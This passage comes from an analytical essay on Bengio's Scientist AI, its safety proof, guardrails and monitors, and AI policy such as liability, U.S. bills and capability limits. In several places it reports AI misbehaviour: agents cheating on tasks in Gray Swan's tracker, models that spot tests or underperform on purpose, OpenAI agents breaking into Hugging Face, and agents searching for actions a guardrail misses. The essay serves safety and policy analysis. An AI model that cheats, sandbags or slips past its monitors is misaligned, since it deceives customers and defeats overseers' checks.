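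LawZero therefore requires that training never depend on what happens after the Predictor gives an answer, a rule it calls consequence-invariance. Training rewards only how well the Predictor explains a fixed set of past data. Developers may not even choose between two saved versions by checking which one forecast better after release. The Predictor can still estimate the effects of its own answers if asked. In an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio compared the Predictor to a climate model, whose forecasts don't change based on whether they would make people do something stupid.

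### When the system refuses to answer

Some true answers are dangerous, so ordinary code around the Predictor uses it to estimate the risk of harm before releasing an answer. LawZero describes a user who asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance of success. The code then has it estimate the probability of serious harm if the user sees this number, and the probability if the user sees nothing. If the probability of harm from showing the number is 30%, the system returns "noprediction".

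The test compares the odds of harm in the two cases. LawZero doesn't give the second figure, but if it were 1%, releasing the answer would multiply the odds of harm by about 42. People have to choose how large an increase to allow, which Bengio considers a decision for society.

### The safety argument of July 2026

LawZero released its mathematical case for the Predictor in July 2026. The main result limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would cause a specified harm with more than an acceptable probability even behind its guardrail:

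chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

The Predictors that the network could be before training can be grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a billion.

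Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a complicated disaster requires many false reassurances that fit together. If a plot succeeds only when the Predictor wrongly approves 40 separate steps, and it has a one in ten chance of approving each independently, the chance of it approving them all is one in 10⁴⁰. They argue that C is small because training never rewards an answer for its consequences, so it does not directly favour Predictors that cause harm.

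The argument depends on C and R being small. The paper gives reasons to think they are, but measures neither. R is the hardest part. A random network is harmless because it cannot do anything useful, but the argument works only if dangerous Predictors are also rare among accurate ones. Errors in an accurate network may share a cause. If a single misunderstanding made the Predictor approve all 40 steps, the chance would be about one in ten again.

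In a LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a commenter worried that the predictor in the original proposal, if powerful enough, would probably form hypotheses about itself, and that mismatches between its model of the world and reality could work like persistent goals. Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden goal would have to show up either in the Explainer's written reasoning or as a large, coordinated pattern of errors, which training penalises. They accept that the network could hold beliefs it cannot express in words.

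The argument also has a narrow scope:

| What it leaves out | Example |
|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | A criminal uses honest forecasts to plan a fraud |
| Honest mistakes | The Predictor has too little data on a new chemical and underestimates its danger |
| Hostile inputs | An attacker searches for questions that the guardrail misjudges |
| Several Predictors together | Two systems respond to each other's forecasts |
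| Agents built on the Predictor | A company uses it to choose actions |

It also assumes that nobody has slanted the data or the prior beliefs towards harm. The paper sets out requirements for sorting the training text, but has no finished algorithm for doing it.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) concludes that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". This makes sense within the theory, because a Predictor closer to the ideal answers is both more accurate and less able to deceive. But the safety tax that matters to buyers is the performance gap between Scientist AI and the best language model at the same price, and the theory does not provide an estimate of that gap.

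### Bengio's claim that it need not cost more

Bengio expects the tax to be small or even negative. Scientist AI can use the same types of neural network, the same chips and nearly the same raw data as language models. Only the training objective and how the data is presented change. If researchers find a better way to give language models a long memory, LawZero can adopt it. These spillovers give Scientist AI a large advantage over designs that need their own chips or methods.

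He also thinks it could be more capable than a language model of the same size. The training makes it look for causes, which tend to stay the same when circumstances change, and its chains of reasoning have to be consistent.

The main reason to doubt that Scientist AI can compete is that it may lack practical skill. Developers taught language models to use computers largely by letting them try tasks and rewarding success, but Scientist AI's rules forbid rewarding a system for its effects on the world. Wiblin pointed out that a year or two earlier, models knew a great deal but struggled to navigate a web page. Bengio answered that Scientist AI could learn from recordings of what other agents did and what happened next. That might work, but the companies that run the most agents have the most recordings.

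LawZero plans two kinds of experiment to settle the question. It can train small models, with fewer than 10 billion adjustable numbers, and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It can also take a large existing model and continue its training with the new objective. The second method is much cheaper than starting again but loses the mathematical guarantee. Bengio said that LawZero had already had trouble measuring the results, because most open-weight models scored worse on standard tests after a little further training of any kind. He suspects that their developers had tuned them to the tests.

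### Why haven't the leading companies adopted it?

Wiblin doubted that Scientist AI would be more capable. If it were, he said, the leading companies would be putting more money and people into it. Bengio replied that the companies didn't really understand the idea because he hadn't yet published the mathematics. He also said they were so absorbed in short-term competition that they focused only on small improvements to the current method. He thought they had the money to pursue Scientist AI but couldn't spare the attention.

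The first answer became weaker once the paper was out. The second is plausible, and Wiblin extended it by suggesting that a company far behind would have more reason to gamble. Suppose the leader is worth $100 billion, and moving a fifth of its staff to Scientist AI would raise its value to $130 billion if the project succeeded and lower it to $80 billion if it failed. With a one-in-three chance of success, trying would reduce its expected value to about $97 billion. At the same odds, a company worth $10 billion that would rise to $60 billion or fall to $5 billion would increase its expected value to about $23 billion by trying.

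Bengio called the suggestion plausible, but neither man could name a suitable company. Copying the leaders is also a good option for a company that is behind, since followers have been catching up within months. Bengio would rather have a coalition of governments pay for the work, because safety benefits everyone but no company can charge everyone for it.

Wiblin's objection is still reasonable evidence against the strongest version of Bengio's claim. Competition can explain why companies neglect an idea that might prove useful in several years, but it is harder to believe that they would all ignore a cheap change that made their next model both safer and better. Small-scale experiments could test that version of the claim within a year or two.

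### C$300 million against frontier budgets

By April 2026, LawZero had raised about US$35 million from philanthropists. On 16 September, LawZero (2026) announced a commitment of up to C$300 million (roughly US$215 million) from Canada and Germany. According to *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026), the money will pay for an office in Berlin and computing capacity in Canada.

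This is a lot of money for a research group, but Bengio puts the cost of training a full-scale model from scratch in the billions. By the earlier estimate, training the 2026 counterpart of Google's Gemini Ultra would cost about $1.8 billion. The whole commitment would cover 12% of that. If costs keep growing 2.4 times a year, it would cover 5% of the cost of an equivalent model in 2027 and 2% in 2028.

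It is not large by the standards of public support for AI either. Canada alone had promised C$240 million to Cohere, which makes ordinary language models (Government of Canada, *Deputy Prime Minister announces $240 million for Cohere*, 2024). In July LawZero also received donated computing resources from Nvidia (LawZero, 2026), which sells chips to most of the leading developers and could sell them for Scientist AI too.

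LawZero doesn't need to match frontier budgets yet, because it plans to prove the idea on small models and then persuade companies or governments to pay for a large one. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, critics argue that leading models are advancing so fast that Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter.

### First a guardrail for other systems

LawZero aims to show its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. At first, they will check the actions of other companies' systems, such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, and block any action that seems too likely to cause harm.

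This would be absorption rather than displacement, since the leading developers would keep their agents and add LawZero's check. Bengio thinks they are much more likely to add a check than to rebuild their systems. Some of the safety would carry over, because a check with no goals of its own has no reason to help an agent hide something. But the agent would keep any unwanted goals it had, and would be harmless only as long as the check worked.

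Developers have already had to choose between a smarter monitor and a more independent one. Wiblin said that Anthropic tried several models as monitors for its Mythos model and chose Mythos itself because it was the smartest. He would value a monitor built differently from the model it checks, even if it were less intelligent. Bengio agreed, though he also accepts that a smarter agent can outwit a weak guardrail.

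Wiblin estimated that adding an equally capable Scientist AI would double computing costs. Bengio called this roughly right, but said that a guardrail could be smaller because it only has to predict harm. He added that monitoring with a second full-size language model also doubles the cost, so a developer that already does this might pay nothing extra for a Scientist AI.

False alarms could be a bigger expense. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. A guardrail that catches 99% of the harmful actions and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the others will stop 99 harmful actions and about 5,000 harmless ones. If an employee needs two minutes to review each blocked action, the reviews will take about 170 hours. A company might accept this to protect a power station, but it would probably switch the guardrail off for routine office work.

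Selling guardrails would give LawZero a niche, and customers would push it to predict harm more accurately, a skill a future agent would need. But guardrail customers have no reason to pay for better planning or programming, so this niche would do less for a future agent than phones and laptops did for the electric car.

### Does agency remove the safety advantage?

Customers want agents, and LawZero eventually wants to build one. The simplest method is to have the Predictor estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal and how likely it is to cause harm. The surrounding code then picks the action most likely to achieve the goal among those with a low enough risk of harm.

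The guardrail is more likely to let a dangerous action through when an agent searches many possible actions for the best one. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one dangerous action in 10,000. An agent that considers a single dangerous action will almost certainly be stopped, but one that considers 10,000 has a 63% chance of finding at least one that gets through, if the errors are independent. An agent trained to get past the guardrail would succeed even more often.

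Bengio's solution is to train a single network for both jobs at the same time. The network would also estimate how reliable its own answers are, and the agent would avoid actions for which the guardrail's estimated reliability is low. He believes the same mathematics can then guarantee the agent's safety. But the July paper doesn't cover such agents, and LawZero described them that month as a subject of current research.

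Using one network to propose actions and check them also makes the check less independent. If the Predictor wrongly predicts that a chemical is harmless, it will both recommend the chemical and approve it. The safety layer in the earlier driverless car example had the same weakness. A Scientist AI that checks somebody else's agent is less likely to share that agent's mistakes.

If Scientist AI became an agent, the guarantee LawZero has published would therefore no longer apply, unless LawZero could prove a new one. The agent could still be safer than current ones, because its goals would be in code that people can read and LawZero would not have trained its network by rewarding the network's effects on the world. Without a proof, LawZero would have to show this by testing, as its competitors do.

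### Language models that people can follow

Scientist AI would explain its answers in words, but its network would be as hard to interpret as any other. Some researchers are trying to make the network itself understandable.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. A transformer is the kind of network behind most language models, and its units normally connect to thousands of others. The team forced nearly all the connections to zero during training, so each unit had only a few. They then removed everything a particular task didn't need and studied what was left.

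One task was to close a quotation in computer code with the same kind of mark that opened it. The team could follow the model's method step by step. Some units detect a quotation mark and whether it is single or double, and a later part of the network copies the opening mark's type to the end of the quotation. For tasks like this, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with similar overall performance.

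Sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, partly because GPUs are bad at skipping zeros. At that rate, a sparse counterpart of a $1.8 billion model would cost between $180 billion and $1.8 trillion. The team also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of active connections, far fewer than leading models have. Its work is more likely to help people understand ordinary models than to produce replacements for them.

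Guide Labs, an American start-up, chose a cheaper compromise with Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model released in February 2026. Most of the information the model uses to choose each word passes through a layer of concepts. Guide Labs supplied labels for some of these concepts, and the model learned others itself. A user can see which concepts contributed to a sentence and strengthen or suppress one without retraining the model.

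| | OpenAI's sparse models | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Up to tens of millions of active connections | 8 billion adjustable numbers |
| What people can follow | Each step of a simple task | Which concepts and training data influenced the output |
| Performance | Far below leading models | About 90% of that of comparable models, by the company's account |
| Extra cost | 100–1,000 times the computation | Labelling the data, though the company reports needing less of it |

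Steerling suggests that some interpretability is practical in a small language model. But a list of concepts explains less than a circuit does. If the model refuses a loan and the list includes "late payments", the bank learns that late payments mattered but not why they mattered as much as they did, because the earlier layers that determine this are still an ordinary network. At 8 billion parameters, Steerling is also much weaker than the leading models, so its natural customers are companies that have narrow tasks and must explain their decisions.

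### Proofs of safety for limited tasks

ARIA, a British research agency, took a more mathematical approach with Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme. Under its plan, experts would build a mathematical model of some part of the world, such as an electricity grid, and define exactly what counts as safe. An AI system would then propose how to run the grid, and a separate program would accept the proposal only if it came with a proof that it met that definition. The AI itself could be opaque, because nobody would have to trust it.

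Safety proofs could work well for a bounded system such as a power grid. Engineers can specify a power line's maximum voltage, and a simple program can check a proof that the line will stay within that limit, even if the proof took enormous effort to find. But the proof relies on a model of the grid, which might leave out a storm or a faulty sensor.

Bengio objects that it cannot work for a general assistant, because nobody can write a formula for harm in matters that involve people and society. Scientist AI would instead use descriptions of harm in ordinary language, and become less certain when a description is ambiguous. This makes it more widely useful, but it would provide a probability instead of a proof.

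ARIA later moved the programme's emphasis from building a special AI system towards mathematical tools that people could use with ordinary leading models. This would be another case of absorption, and probably a useful one. As leading models get better at writing proofs, their work becomes easier to check in fields where people can define what is safe.

### Safety gains in the leading designs

Buyers may not want a new design if the current one becomes safe enough. Two results from late 2026 show that developers can make large improvements without changing the basic method.

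The first is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the company removed material on cyberattacks from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Despite giving up some dangerous ability, the model still led all open-weight models on a general index in December.

The sacrifice was small, however. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement. The better model is available to people who want to attack computer networks as well as to ordinary customers. Because the weights are public, other people can also train the missing knowledge back in.

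The second result comes from Gray Swan, a security company that tested how often AI agents cheat on tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) covers 25 scenarios:

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

All five are scaled systems, yet the worst cheated nearly 80 times as often as the best. Differences in training within the leading approach clearly have a large effect on cheating. GPT-6.2 Astra was also one of the two most capable public models, so its buyers didn't have to accept a weaker product to get an agent that cheats less.

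Cheating hurts the customer, who pays for work that the agent only pretended to do. We should therefore expect competition to reduce cheating, and with it the demand for a different design among customers who mainly want reliable work. Competition does much less to prevent rare disasters that would mostly hurt people other than the customer.

Tests like these are also poor evidence about such disasters. If an agent misbehaves in none of 1,000 runs, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as three in 1,000. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, a tester would need about three million clean runs, in situations like those where the disaster might happen. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that models can recognise a test and change their behaviour. If a model does this, even three million clean runs would not be enough.

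A model can also behave well on average and still fail seriously. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio attributes such incidents to how developers train agents. Models first imitate people, who have goals, and then learn by trial and error to do whatever earns reward. More capable models are better at finding ways to earn reward, including ways their developers didn't intend, so he expects the failures to become more severe unless the training changes.

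Bengio presents this as a hypothesis. Gray Swan's results are some evidence against its simplest version, since the two most capable models in the table cheated least. The results don't refute it, because an agent that cheats less often could still do more damage when it does. Scientist AI has not yet passed any comparable test. LawZero's mathematics could replace some of those millions of runs, but only after experiments show that its assumptions hold for a real network.

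## What governments can do to shift the choice of AI design

Canada and Germany are funding LawZero's research. Governments can also help a safer design by changing who pays for accidents, which products hospitals may buy, or how fast the leading developers may advance.

| Tool | What it changes | When it helps a different design |
|---|---|---|
| Research subsidy | How fast the design improves | It gets close enough to the leader to attract private money |
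| Public computing power | The fixed cost of training | It runs well on the chips the government owns |
| Procurement | The number of early users | The government wants what later buyers will want |
| Liability | Who pays for harm | It does less harm, and victims can prove their losses and collect |
| Mandate | Which products are legal | A working substitute exists |
| Limits on leading systems | How fast the leader improves | It stays under the limit and keeps improving |

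Publicly funded computing power would help Scientist AI much more than spiking networks, which cannot use ordinary AI chips efficiently. The amounts would have to be large. Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, mentions a plan to raise billions more for LawZero, about the cost of one full-scale training run.

### Why research follows the leader

Economists studying energy worked out how a subsidy can redirect research. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models a country that makes goods with a clean input and a dirty one, such as solar and coal power. The dirty technology starts out more advanced. Scientists choose which technology to improve, and a successful scientist earns the profits for one period.

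Scientists favor the leading technology because each improvement builds on a better technology and sells in a larger market. But the scarcer input fetches a higher price, which attracts scientists to the lagging technology. If buyers can easily replace one input with the other, this price effect is too weak to offset the leader's advantages. All the scientists then work on the dirty technology, and the gap widens every year.

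If scientists are equally likely to succeed with either technology, and each improvement is small, the profit from clean research relative to dirty research is roughly

(A_c/A_d)^((1 − α)(ε − 1))

Here A_c and A_d are the quality of the clean and dirty technologies, and α is the share of machines in the cost of producing each input. The elasticity of substitution, ε, measures how strongly buyers switch when relative prices change. With α = 1/3 and ε = 4, the exponent is 2, so if the clean technology is half as good as the dirty one, its researchers earn about a quarter as much as those working on the dirty one.

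A subsidy would have to make clean research more than four times as profitable to attract the scientists. If they then improved the clean technology by 10% a year, it would overtake the dirty technology in eight years, and scientists would keep working on it without the subsidy. If the government waited five years while the dirty technology improved at the same rate, the subsidy would have to make clean research more than ten times as profitable and last 13 years.

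A temporary subsidy is enough only if ε is at least 1/(1 − α), or 1.5 in this example. Between 1 and 1.5, scientists move to the clean technology but people keep using more of the dirty one, so the government has to keep intervening. Below 1, the two inputs are complements, meaning buyers want them together, and only an end to economic growth prevents disaster. In all these cases, Acemoglu and colleagues would also tax the dirty input, since a subsidy does little about today's pollution.

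Research responds to incentives in this way. Air conditioners became more energy-efficient after oil prices rose. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous report ample evidence that energy prices affect innovation in *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics*. It is harder to show that a temporary push can permanently change the direction of research.

### Are safer and scaled AI close substitutes?

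Safer, weaker AI systems are often close substitutes for more powerful ones when they only have to do a single job. A bank can score loans with an interpretable model or a neural network, and could switch if the price or quality changed. For general office work, the two kinds are not yet close substitutes, because no bounded system can do most of what a leading assistant does. Scientist AI could become a close substitute if it works as Bengio hopes.

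A guardrail is a complement to an AI agent, because it is useful only when there is an agent to check. In the model, when two inputs are complements, research goes to the less advanced one, even without a subsidy. This is plausible for guardrails, since a company with very capable agents gains more from a better check on them. But better guardrails would also lead companies to use more agents. The model's pessimistic conclusion about complements doesn't apply to guardrails, however, because the model assumes that every unit of the dirty input does the same harm, and a guardrail is meant to reduce the harm each agent does.

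The model also has a fixed number of scientists, so a large enough subsidy draws all of them away from the leader. The AI subsidies of 2026 were far too small for that. They paid for some researchers to work on another design while the leaders kept improving theirs. The gap never closes if both designs improve by 10% a year.

Spillovers make this less discouraging. Scientist AI can reuse the leaders' network designs, and Acemoglu and colleagues say their results hold even with some spillover between technologies. Still, a subsidy of a few hundred million dollars is more likely to show whether Scientist AI works than to move most of the industry's researchers to it.

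### Learning which design is harmful

In the energy model, everyone knows which technology is dirty. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, models the choice between two new technologies, A and B, when nobody knows whether either is harmful. In each of two periods, researchers choose which to improve, and then each sector of the economy chooses which to use. Some sectors are better suited to A and others to B.

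People discover harm only by using a technology. Let µ be the initial chance that it is harmful. If a share I of sectors uses it and no harm appears, the chance falls to

µ(1 − I) / (µ(1 − I) + 1 − µ)

Suppose 30 of 100 technologies are harmful. If 80% of sectors use each one, harm appears in 24, so 6 of the 76 technologies with no observed harm are still harmful, or about 8%. If only 20% of sectors use each one, harm appears in 6, so 24 of the 94 with no observed harm are still harmful, or about 26%.

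A popular design gains a better safety record just by being popular, which is another increasing return. A regulator who relies on experience in use will tend to trust the leading design more, even if the two designs seemed equally risky at the start.

### Why Gans would sometimes improve the harmful technology

Gans assumes that each successful round of research adds a fixed amount to a technology's usefulness, while the harm stays the same. Suppose each round adds 10 and the harm is 14. Technology A has had one successful round, and people now know it is harmful. It is worth 10 − 14 = −4, so nobody should use it. After another successful round, it would be worth 20 − 14 = 6.

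Nobody has developed B yet, and it has a 30% chance of being harmful. After one successful round it would be worth 5.8, which is 10 minus an expected harm of 4.2. A planner who wants the best result for society would therefore put slightly more researchers on A, although A is known to be harmful. Gans calls this doubling down. If B's chance of harm were 20%, B would be worth 7.2 and would get more of the researchers.

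The result reverses if harm grows with capability. If A did twice as much harm after its second round, it would be worth 20 − 28 = −8, and improving it would make matters worse. Gans also considers this case and finds that a technology is then worth using either at every level of quality or at none. An AI agent that might break into computers is closer to this case, because the skills that make it useful also make it dangerous.

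Gans also gives a reason to support the lagging technology even if neither technology is harmful. Researchers choose a project by their average chance of sharing in a success. They ignore that someone who leaves a small project for a crowded one can badly hurt the first while adding little to the second. Under some assumptions about how a project's chance of success depends on the number of people working on it, this leads too many researchers to work on the leading technology.

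### Bans, taxes and liability

Gans compares four ways to regulate A once people know it is harmful:

| Policy | Effect |
|---|---|
| Ban research on A | People keep using the existing version, which does more harm than good |
| Ban the use of A | The harm stops, but nobody improves A enough to make it worth using |
| Tax A by the harm it does | People use A only if it improves enough, but B escapes the tax because nobody has evidence against it |
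| Make users and suppliers pay for harm afterwards | They also have to consider the chance that B is harmful |

Each policy does at least as well as the one above it, so liability is the best of them. It also suits a safer design because developers who cause less harm pay less, so the regulator doesn't have to know in advance which design is safer.

The payments would have to be large to change what buyers choose. In the earlier invented example, a firm gained $80 a month from the leading model and $58 from a bounded system. Assuming the bounded system harmed no outsiders, the firm would switch only if liability added more than $22 a month to the price of the leading model. That equals one $264,000 accident a year for every thousand customers.

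Liability works less well for disasters, because they may give no warning. Suppose a design has a 30% chance of being dangerous and, if it is, each year of wide use brings a 1% chance of disaster. After five years without a disaster, the chance that the design is dangerous is still 29%.

A company also cannot pay more than it owns. If it has $500 billion and takes a one in 1,000 risk of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $10 billion, but the company expects to pay only $500 million and would take the risk for any profit above that. Gans includes such a limit and finds that it leads to too much use of technologies whose harm is uncertain. He adds that the case for bans becomes stronger if the harm is so large that no likely progress could outweigh it. There is also a case for testing first if laboratory research can reveal harm before anybody uses the technology.

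### Acemoglu and Lensman's case for waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) makes different assumptions, which lead to much more caution. In its model, each sector can switch from an old, safe technology to a new one that improves faster but might cause a disaster. The damage grows with the new technology's capability, and some sectors cannot switch back. Society learns about the danger over time, regardless of how many sectors have switched.

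The best policy is then to let the least dangerous sectors adopt the technology first and the others follow as disaster comes to seem less likely. In one example, the technology has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, which would take 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop. The chance of disaster falls to about 8% after 20 years without one, and to about 3% after 40 years.

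Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, but almost 60 years if the new one improves by 3.8%. Faster progress calls for slower adoption because the possible damage also grows faster, and because a short delay loses little of the technology's large future value. When the damage is small compared with the benefits, faster progress calls for faster adoption instead.

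The 40 and 60 years are illustrations, not forecasts. They also depend on people learning about a technology's harms while they wait to use it. If harm appears only in use, as Gans assumes, nobody learns about it while the technology is kept out of every sector. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that experimenting in a few sectors may be worthwhile if early use helps people learn.

They do not expect companies to choose the right sectors by themselves, because the uses most harmful to society may be profitable. Their example is disinformation that damages democracy but earns money for social media companies. One solution is to keep the new technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a certain date, while other sectors choose freely. For AI, this would create a protected niche in work such as running power grids. A different design would benefit only if the grid companies bought it instead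 of keeping their old software.

### California's suit and the return of liability

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). The break-in was a good test of liability because the harm had already happened, investigators knew whose agents had caused it, and OpenAI could afford to pay.

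If California wins a large award, developers will probably spend more on containing their agents. They would switch to a different design only if containment cost more than the agents were worth, and one case is unlikely to raise the cost that much.

Lawmakers had been moving away from liability before 2026. California's governor vetoed a bill called SB 1047 in 2024, and later state bills dropped its liability provisions and concentrated on transparency (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The SAFE AI Act, a proposal in Congress, would bring liability back by holding developers responsible for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That description seems to fit the break-in well. A system that only answers questions takes few such actions, so this rule would give developers some reason to offer one.

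### Three bills in Congress

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the SAFE AI Act with two other bills, MONITOR and a revised version of FRONTIER. None had become law by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have somebody evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how they do this:

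| Bill | Main requirement | Which design it favours |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, binding safety standards and liability | Mostly safer versions of the present design, but liability and required human oversight favour systems that act less on their own |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Safer versions of the present design, unless simpler systems need no approval |
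| FRONTIER Act | Checks by independent organisations, with no binding federal standards | Safer versions of the present design |

A regulator that tests behaviour will mostly encourage developers to improve the behaviour of the models they already have. Its staff will develop their tests on language models, because those are what developers submit. A company with a different design might struggle to get the regulator to accept a mathematical proof or a short list of permitted commands as evidence of safety. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by letting developers choose how to show that they meet a standard.

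Supporters of FRONTIER think private inspectors would adapt faster than fixed rules. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of the organisation Fathom calls for competition among verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. But inspectors may have a reason to be lenient if developers choose and pay them. Government inspectors have less reason to please developers, but there have to be enough of them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a similar plan and warns that a rule on releases is only as strong as the agency's capacity to keep up with them. It adds that with roughly five leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new private industry.

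The SAFE AI Act might also come too late to affect the next few generations of models. The government could stop a dangerous model almost immediately, but most other measures wouldn't start for 18 months. If training computation keeps growing fourfold a year, leading models will use eight times as much by then.

States could act sooner. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that an earlier Senate draft would have overridden state AI laws. In a letter published by ARI (2026), more than a dozen advocacy groups asked senators to let states go further. All three bills would allow this, and *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling". A large state could therefore create a niche for a different design, as California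 tried to do for electric cars.

### Who can afford to comply

Evaluations and paperwork are mostly fixed costs. If they come to $20 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of its revenue on them, while one with $100 million spends 20%. A new design usually comes from a small organisation, so even a rule that treats every design equally can protect the leaders.

Exemptions can prevent this. The original FRONTIER bill of July 2026 varied its duties with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft before it covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue. But a size-based exemption also covers a small company that builds a dangerous agent in the usual way. An exemption for systems that cannot act outside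 a narrow field would help bounded designs more.

Penalties can also be too small to matter to the leaders. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that that draft set a civil penalty of $1 million per violation. This is less than 0.1% of the estimated $1.8 billion cost of training a leading model. But the penalty in the railway coupler law was larger than the cost of complying.

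Large developers can also influence the rules. A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers leaked in October 2026. It would let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft put the company's business interests first and might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

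### Limits on how capable AI may become

Limiting the leading models could help a weaker design more than any of these rules, because it would give the weaker design time to catch up. In the example where a bounded system leaves a firm with $58 a month and the leading model leaves it with $80, suppose the bounded system becomes 10% more valuable each year at the same price. After three years it leaves the firm with about $81, so the firm switches if a limit has held the leading model at its original value. If the leading model has also improved by 10% a year, it leaves the firm with $113, and the gap between the two has grown from $22 to about $32 a month.

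The SAFE AI Act would let the regulator require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what they put into development. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research, which could otherwise become the leading companies' strongest source of increasing returns.

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, made their own proposal for limits on AI capability on 30 November 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that developers would agree on a series of limits and pass each one only after showing adequate safeguards. OpenAI's chief scientist suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally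 likely ones.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also expected such a limit to push developers to use more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

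If Kaplan is right, a government's choice of measure could favour the wrong design. A limit on prediction would leave developers free to use more reinforcement learning, which Bengio blames for much of the danger in current agents. It might also restrict Scientist AI, whose purpose is to predict well. A limit on what a system may do without human approval would be better for Scientist AI and for bounded systems.

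Both proposals would slow progress on the current design but keep it in use. Developers who already have the best models would start the slowdown with the most customers and revenue. They could use that revenue to make their models cheaper, so a safer rival would still need funding to take advantage of the delay.

### Competition between countries

American developers often argue that if they slow down, China will get ahead. In December 2026, the best open-weight model from Moonshot, a Chinese company, was about three months behind the leaders. If only American companies obeyed a freeze, they might lose their lead in about three months. It could take longer if Moonshot learns partly from the leading models, because those would stop improving.

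Bengio rejects the argument about China because he thinks neither country is prepared to build such AI safely. That is a reason for one country to hold back alone only if the danger is large enough. Suppose a country gains 10 if it alone builds very advanced AI and loses 10 if its rival alone does. Each country that builds it adds a probability r of a disaster in which both countries lose 100.

If the risk, r, is 8%, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Yet each expects to lose 16 if both race and nothing if both hold back, so they need an agreement. If r is above 10%, each country does better by holding back, even if the other races. Governments that disagree about the risk will therefore disagree about whether stopping first is in their interest.

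International agreement would be less necessary if safer AI were a good substitute for the riskier kind. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2009), an earlier version of the energy paper, found that regulation in rich countries alone might prevent a global disaster if clean and dirty technologies were close enough substitutes. The AI equivalent would be a safer design that became good enough for developers everywhere to copy, which a limit on American models would not achieve by itself.

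### What an agreement would have to verify

In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic weapons under international control. The plan failed within a year because, in Bengio's words, neither side would step out of the race first. A country is more willing to stop if it can check that its rival has stopped too, and some promises about AI are easier to check than others:

| Promise | What inspectors would need to see | Main difficulty |
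|---|---|---|
| Use no more than a certain amount of computation | Chips and electricity use at data centres | Companies can move chips through other countries |
| Stay below a level of capability | Tests of every advanced model, including unreleased ones | A developer can hide a model, or the model can do badly on purpose |
| Use only a certain kind of design | Training code, data and rewards | These are trade secrets, and the same chips can train either kind |

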